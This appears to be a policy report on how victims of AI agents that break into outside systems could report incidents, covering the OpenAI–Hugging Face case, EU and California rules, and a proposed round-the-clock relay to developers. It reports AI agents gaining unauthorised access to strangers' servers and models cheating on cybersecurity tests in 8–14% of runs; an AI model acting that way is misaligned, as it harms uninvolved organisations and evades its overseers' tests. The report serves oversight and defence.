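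The press named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of formal requests from the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the office sent the requests after finding the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests sent to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers tests at all.

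As of December 6, 2026, the Commission hadn't opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU, and that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on those grounds wouldn't depend on whether the companies had to report the incidents, so it might leave that question unanswered.

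### How broad should the duty to report be?

The best argument for narrow reporting duties is that testers want bad behaviour to show up in tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites an AISI finding that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, in 8% to 14% of cases. If the same rates held across the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, a rule covering every attempt to cheat would have produced between 11,000 and 20,000 reports from one company. The Office of Emergency Services would not have time to read that many. A company that had to report every attempt might also run fewer tests.

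Cost and readiness are also reasons to go slowly. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready, and the Council warned in its text of a significant rise in compliance costs. A broader law might also fail to pass, and then it would produce no reports. Governor Newsom had vetoed a previous attempt by State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that would be meaningful and that the governor would sign.

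Supporters of broader duties point out that disclosure currently depends heavily on companies' goodwill. The think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that everything the public knows about the case comes from what two companies were willing to disclose. It wants the EU to clarify the rules for incidents with models that aren't yet on the market, and points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further and wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

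The two sides disagree in principle but could come closer in practice. The case for exempting tests from reporting is strong while a test stays inside the lab, but much weaker once an agent has entered a stranger's computer, because the stranger never agreed to take part and the developer may be the only one who knows. A duty to report unauthorised access to an outsider's system would have covered three incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 runs, plus a fourth that it found later. OpenAI, which had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by late September, would have had more to report, but still few enough incidents for an authority to read about them all.

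Such a trigger would be harder to apply to agents in ordinary use, because millions of people run them and an agent that briefly logs in to the wrong account may do no harm. Lawmakers would need to set a minimum severity for those cases, though it could be far below 10 deaths or $100 million. They would also have to decide whether the report should go to the victim as well as to the state, since a company with a stranger's agent on its server most needs to receive the report itself.

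## What channels between developers and affected organisations have been proposed?

Researchers and officials have proposed sending reports of AI incidents to developers, industry bodies, government offices or independent investigators. Most of these proposals are meant for learning from incidents afterwards. No channel known to exist in December 2026 lets a victim who can't tell whose agent is responsible send an urgent complaint to every developer that might be able to identify it. The FLARE-AI tool can send one report to several organisations, but it is for reporting flaws, not attacks in progress.

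### Reports to the developer

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied how nine American industries, including aviation, rail and healthcare, report accidents. They suggest that AI developers, and companies that build services on their models, set up systems to receive and investigate user reports.

Reporting directly to the developer is fast, but the victim has to know which developer to contact. Victims may also turn to someone else first. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with a product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent hasn't bought anything, but would probably also start with a familiar company, such as a hosting provider or GitHub. Developers would therefore need a way to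 receive reports from those companies as well as from victims.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares the public safety frameworks of 11 developers. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI) explicitly describe channels for reporting problems. The other five (Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and xAI) don't, though they may have channels that their frameworks don't mention. The comparison of intake forms showed that even developers with a channel mostly designed it for researchers.

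### Reports to an industry body

An industry body could pass one report to many developers, most obviously the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member received a complaint and found nothing in its logs, it could presumably pass the details to the others. But the agreement is between members, so an outside party such as a wiki moderator would first have to find a member willing to help.

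Companies in banking, electricity and other industries warn one another about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Wei and Heim read the plan's advice on incident response as mostly about attacks on AI systems. A centre with that focus might not seek reports of AI agents hacking others. There is no sign yet that such a centre takes reports from people harmed by AI agents.

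Voluntary schemes also need companies to join. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part in a confidential system for reporting close calls, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be reluctant too, because they compete with one another and guard information about their models. But a victim's complaint is easier to share, because it contains details such as account names and times, which reveal little about how a developer trained its model.

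### Reports to a government office

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. All of them would go to a body independent of the company, such as a government agency. In 2025 a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended a similar mix for California, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Bills in Congress have proposed voluntary reporting through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

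Experience in medicine supports a mix of reporting channels. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Mandatory reporting brings in far more reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers send 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database because the law requires them to. But companies can report only what they know about. In a study of an emergency room, healthcare workers identified the most new incidents, and patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others.

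Aviation gives an idea of how much extra reporters can add. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), mostly through one central system, with at least ten others contributing. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. Outsiders might add more for AI agents, because they often see things the operator can't, but nobody has measured this.

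A victim of an AI agent could report the harm to a single office, which would find the right developer and forward the report. The National Response Center, run by the US Coast Guard, already does this for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, forwarding each report to the agency responsible. The offices that receive AI incident reports today don't offer this service. California's, for example, takes reports from the public only about very serious events and has no express duty to pass them on.

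#### Should the office be able to punish anyone?

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because people disclose less when a report could lead to a fine. They suggest that the two goals may need separate systems.

Wei and Heim's best example of a system for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. The FAA, which regulates aviation, had NASA run the system because NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes details that would identify the person reporting, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied this system and also had NASA run it, but attracted only 23 companies, so NASA's involvement can't fully explain the success in aviation. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA's decision to involve the industry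 early in the design.

A reporting system meant for learning should include near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An AI incident reporting system that accepted only reports of serious harm would have excluded the attack that Sinan Can Demir helped to stop.

But ASRS is a poor model for emergencies. Pilots typically file reports after the flight, when the danger is over, whereas a victim of an AI agent may need someone to stop the agent within hours.

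### Reports to an independent investigator

On July 28, 2026, METR proposed that AI companies keep a systematic record of incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. The investigators would ask what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would also look for causes in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

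Information from the developer's records would go to the investigators and then to the public. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. This process would do more to protect future victims than to help the current one.

The investigators would also depend on the developer for access. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can work with groups such as METR and compel documents and testimony. CSET has also proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents.

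The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, can't regulate the companies involved, and Wei and Heim think this makes them more willing to cooperate. The board also lets outside parties take part, and they often do so to gain access to information. A similar body for AI could let an organisation such as Hugging Face join the investigation and see the developer's evidence about its own systems.

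#### Could the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI help a victim?

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside researchers, often called embedded evaluators, work inside their companies. These evaluators could probably pass on a victim's report, but taking such reports doesn't seem to be part of their job.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices, help assess its models and "report incidents" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The pledge seems to mean that evaluators would tell others about incidents they learned of at the company. It doesn't mention people outside the company reporting incidents to the evaluators.

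In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator.

In November, OpenAI named four groups to carry out embedded assessments: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six has four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

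If a victim wrote to METR, the METR staff working at Anthropic could ask someone at the company to search the logs. But that team has six people and long assessments to finish, so it can't also answer urgent messages day and night. Most developers have no such team for victims to contact.

Critics also doubt how much the evaluators can do. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it is more restrictive, but welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners.

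Developers also control what evaluators publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say so. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. An evaluator who took a victim's report would need the developer's permission to tell the victim what the agent did to their server, even though those details would seldom include information of that kind.

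### What a report would need to contain

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* includes a template for reports to an outside body. The person reporting can be a developer, deployer, user or "third party", and the template includes a field for the number of non-users the incident affected. People can mark dates as known, estimated or unknown.

A victim would still struggle to use the form. It requires the model's name and version, which Demir couldn't have supplied, and has no fields for network addresses or account names, which a developer could use to find the agent. It records when someone detected the incident but, like the main databases, not who did.

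Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered the views of 23 experts on what a report about an AI agent should include. Their list covers the agent's memory, how independently it could act, the tools it used and the messages it exchanged. They focus mainly on agents that an attacker has taken over, but suggest that the same information could be useful when the agent itself causes the harm. The operator or developer holds nearly all of this information.

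A short form for the victim and a longer one for the developer would therefore make sense. The template can already link the two, because the body that receives the first report gives it a number for later reports to use. A victim could open a case with a few account names and times, and the developer could add the agent's records under the same number.

### How a working channel could handle an attack

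Suppose a small company hosts websites for 3,000 shops. An engineer sees thousands of strange requests coming from one shop's server. Somebody has logged in with a valid access key, created an account called "maint-sync7" and left a script that reads as if an AI wrote it. The company can't tell whose agent it was.

In this invented example, eight AI developers have set up a relay, a small non-profit office that forwards reports to all of them and has staff on duty at all hours.

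| Time | What happens | Main design choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:10 a.m. | The engineer notices the traffic | None yet |
| 2:40 | The hosting company reports it to the relay | What to send |
| 2:50 | The relay confirms who sent the report and forwards it to the eight developers | Proof of identity and confidentiality |
| 3:50 | All eight must have acknowledged it | Deadlines |
| 4:35 | One developer finds a match | How much evidence is enough |
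| 4:50 | The developer pauses the agent | Who has the authority |
| 6:00 | The hosting company receives a record of what the agent did | What to disclose |
| 6:50 | All eight must have given an answer | Deadlines |

#### What the hosting company sends

The company sends indicators, which are pieces of evidence that a developer can search for. These are the network addresses involved, the account name, the script and the login times.

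The attacked server's address may be more useful to a developer than the address the attack came from, because the agent probably had to include the server's address in a command, which the developer can find in its logs.

The company also wants to find out who has its access key without sending the key to eight other companies. It can instead send a hash, a code calculated from the key that can't be directly turned back into it. Each developer then hashes any keys in its logs and looks for a match.

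This is safe for a long random key but not for a short password, which somebody could find by hashing every possibility. A computer that tries 10 billion passwords a second would get through all of the roughly 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters in 21 seconds. The same computer would need more than a billion trillion years for a random 128-bit key. The company should change exposed passwords and leave them out of the report.

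#### Identity and confidentiality

The relay gives the company a code to add to the public records of its internet domain, which only someone who controls the domain can do. Website owners already do this when they apply for security certificates. The check takes minutes but doesn't prove that the report is accurate. A bystander such as Demir, who doesn't control the affected system, could still send a report. Developers would search for a match but wouldn't send him details of what the agent had done.

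Wei and Heim note that people may be more willing to report anonymously, but that anonymity makes follow-up difficult. The hosting company wants an answer to its report, so the relay has to know which company sent it. The relay can't hide the company's identity from the developers, because the address of the attacked server reveals it. Hashing the address wouldn't help, since a developer could recover it by hashing all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, which takes a computer under a second. The relay instead has the developers agree to use reports only for finding and stopping agents, and to delete them after 30 days if there is no match.

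#### Deadlines and answers

Each developer has one hour to acknowledge the report and four to reply with "match", "no match" or "unable to search". A developer answers "unable to search" if it has deleted the relevant logs or the customer had opted out of data storage, because a "no match" might lead the hosting company to wrongly rule that developer out.

Eight replies of "no match" wouldn't rule out an AI agent, because the agent could have been using an open-weight model on someone's own computer.

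#### Stopping the agent and cleaning up

At 4:35 one developer finds the server's address and the matching key in a single customer's session. Either alone could be a coincidence, but together they are strong evidence. An engineer reads the session, confirms that the agent broke in, and pauses it.

The engineer is authorised to pause a session without waking a manager, but doesn't close the customer's account yet, because the customer may not have known what the agent was doing, or someone may have stolen the customer's credentials. The developer contacts the customer to find out.

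Pausing the model doesn't stop a program the agent already left on the server. The developer therefore sends the hosting company a list of the commands the agent ran there, the files it read or changed, the accounts and keys it created, and anything it left running. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that clocks on different systems may disagree, so the developer also states how its times compare with those in the company's report.

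The list leaves out the customer's name and unrelated conversations. The hosting company may need the name later to claim compensation, and could get it with the customer's consent or through a court.

#### Who pays

The hosting company pays nothing to report. The developers fund the relay in proportion to their revenue and pay for their own searches. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes about ten employees, or around $2 million a year at $200,000 each, which is a small cost for the largest developers. Developers can fund the relay without controlling its records. The FAA, for example, pays for ASRS, but NASA keeps the reports.

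#### What the relay would have changed in 2026

The relay could have shortened the Hugging Face case by up to a week. If Hugging Face had sent the relay the hostname of OpenAI's server on July 13, OpenAI might have recognised the name that day. Hugging Face had already removed the agents by then, so the relay might have mainly helped OpenAI, whose agents were still active on its own network.

The relay would have done nothing for the two organisations in Anthropic's cases that hadn't noticed the break-ins. Only Anthropic could start that conversation.

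### How a developer could reach a victim that doesn't reply

A developer that finds a break-in should probably warn the victim before it has finished investigating, because in the meantime the victim may delete logs it needs or leave a stolen password in use. The developer can say how confident it is and send corrections later.

The victim may mistake a developer's warning for a scam, since an unexpected email from a famous AI company about a break-in, with a link to click, looks like phishing. The developer could give the victim a case number to look up on its official website, and leave out links, attachments and requests for passwords. It should send the details of the break-in only after the recipient has proved control of the affected system, since a description of how the agent got in would also help another intruder.

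Anthropic at first could reach only two of the three organisations it had identified in July. A developer in that position could follow a schedule like this one:

| Time since the developer found the break-in | Step |
| --- | --- |
| First day | Write to the victim's security contact and telephone its main office |
| Second day | Ask the victim's hosting company and domain registrar to forward the warning |
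| Fourth day | Ask the national cybersecurity team in the victim's country to make contact |
| Seventh day | Tell the data protection regulator if the agent copied personal information |
| Thirtieth day | Publish an account that doesn't identify the victim, and keep trying |

A developer can sometimes protect an affected organisation without getting a reply from it. If the agent found a key to a cloud service, the developer can ask the company that issued the key to cancel it. GitHub already alerts some service providers when it finds their customers' keys in public code. But cancelling a key without warning can break the victim's software, so the issuer has to weigh that against the risk of leaving the key active.

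The developer shouldn't log in to the victim's server to remove what its agent left behind, because that would be a second unauthorised entry. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American servers whose owners hadn't removed them, and then tried to notify the owners. A developer could ask the authorities to carry out a similar removal, or ask the hosting company to disconnect the server.

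The developer also needs to keep its records until the victim has had a fair chance to ask for them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and warn that this period may end before anybody recognises a slow attack. Anthropic found its January break-in at least six months later, so a developer that kept logs only for the minimum period might have had nothing to give the victim. The records may contain the victim's personal data, so the developer should limit who can open them.

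### Objections to a shared channel

#### False reports could swamp it

AI makes it easy to produce long, convincing reports that are worthless. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after receiving too many such reports. A relay that paid no rewards would attract fewer people looking for money, but it would still get honest mistakes, automated complaints and attempts to get a competitor's agent shut down.

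Automatic searches can filter out most of the irrelevant reports. Suppose the relay forwards 1,000 reports a day to a developer whose agents caused the harm in ten of them. A search for any single matching indicator finds nine of the ten but also wrongly matches 5% of the rest, or about 50 reports. Staff then have to read 59 matches a day, of which only 15% are correct. If the search requires two matching indicators, it might find eight of the ten and wrongly match five others, leaving staff with 13 matches a day, most of them correct.

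The stricter search misses one more attack a day, so the developer could check single matches later, when staff have time. Wei and Heim warn that reporting systems with low thresholds can fill up with reports of little use. A relay can use a lower threshold than a government office that has to read every report, as long as the searches work roughly this well.

#### Attackers could exploit it

The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worry about leaks from incident reports and attacks on the reporting system itself. A relay would hold a list of recently breached companies, some of which wouldn't yet have fixed the weakness. Organisations that handle sensitive AI information already attract attackers. METR disclosed in August that somebody stole one of its keys for using public models and that attackers later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

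The relay can reduce the damage from a leak by deleting reports soon after forwarding them. But the eight developers would still have copies, and any one developer could suffer a break-in.

A criminal could also use the relay to find out whether a developer was able to trace an agent. The criminal could have the agent attack a server the criminal owned, report the attack and wait for the answer. This would be risky, because a developer that found a match would pause the agent and examine the account. But an answer of "no match" would be useful to the criminal. Developers could limit this misuse by refusing to explain how they search and by looking for people who file many reports about their own servers.

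#### Developers could fear lawsuits

A developer that confirms a match gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit, so its lawyers may prefer to answer "unable to search". Legal protection like that in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) may not solve this, because it excludes accidents and crimes, and a break-in that does real damage is closer to those than to a pilot's minor mistake. Giving developers full immunity would leave the victim to pay for the harm.

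Lawmakers could offer a narrower protection, under which a warning isn't an admission of fault and courts should treat a prompt warning as a sign of reasonable care. The victim could still sue over the original break-in.

They could also make the warning compulsory, so that staying silent also carries legal risk. There is some evidence that compulsory notice works. Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

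Car makers, too, have used vague rules to avoid handing over documents about safety defects. A duty to warn victims would therefore need a clear trigger, such as unauthorised access. Even then, a developer could avoid the duty by not searching its logs. The relay makes this harder, because a developer that has received a victim's report can't easily claim that it had no reason to look.

#### Small operators could struggle

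A shop that runs a single AI agent can't have someone answering urgent messages at night. In the example, it can reply in the morning because the developer searches the logs and pauses the agent. Small developers would find it harder to respond at night, but they could run the relay's search software automatically and call an employee only when it found a match.

The burden is heaviest for a small operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computer, because nobody else has the logs. It would be reasonable to ask such an operator to keep the logs for a few months and publish a contact address that somebody checks every day. Some operators would ignore the request, and their victims would have to rely on the hosting company or internet provider to cut off the agent, as victims of ordinary hackers do now.
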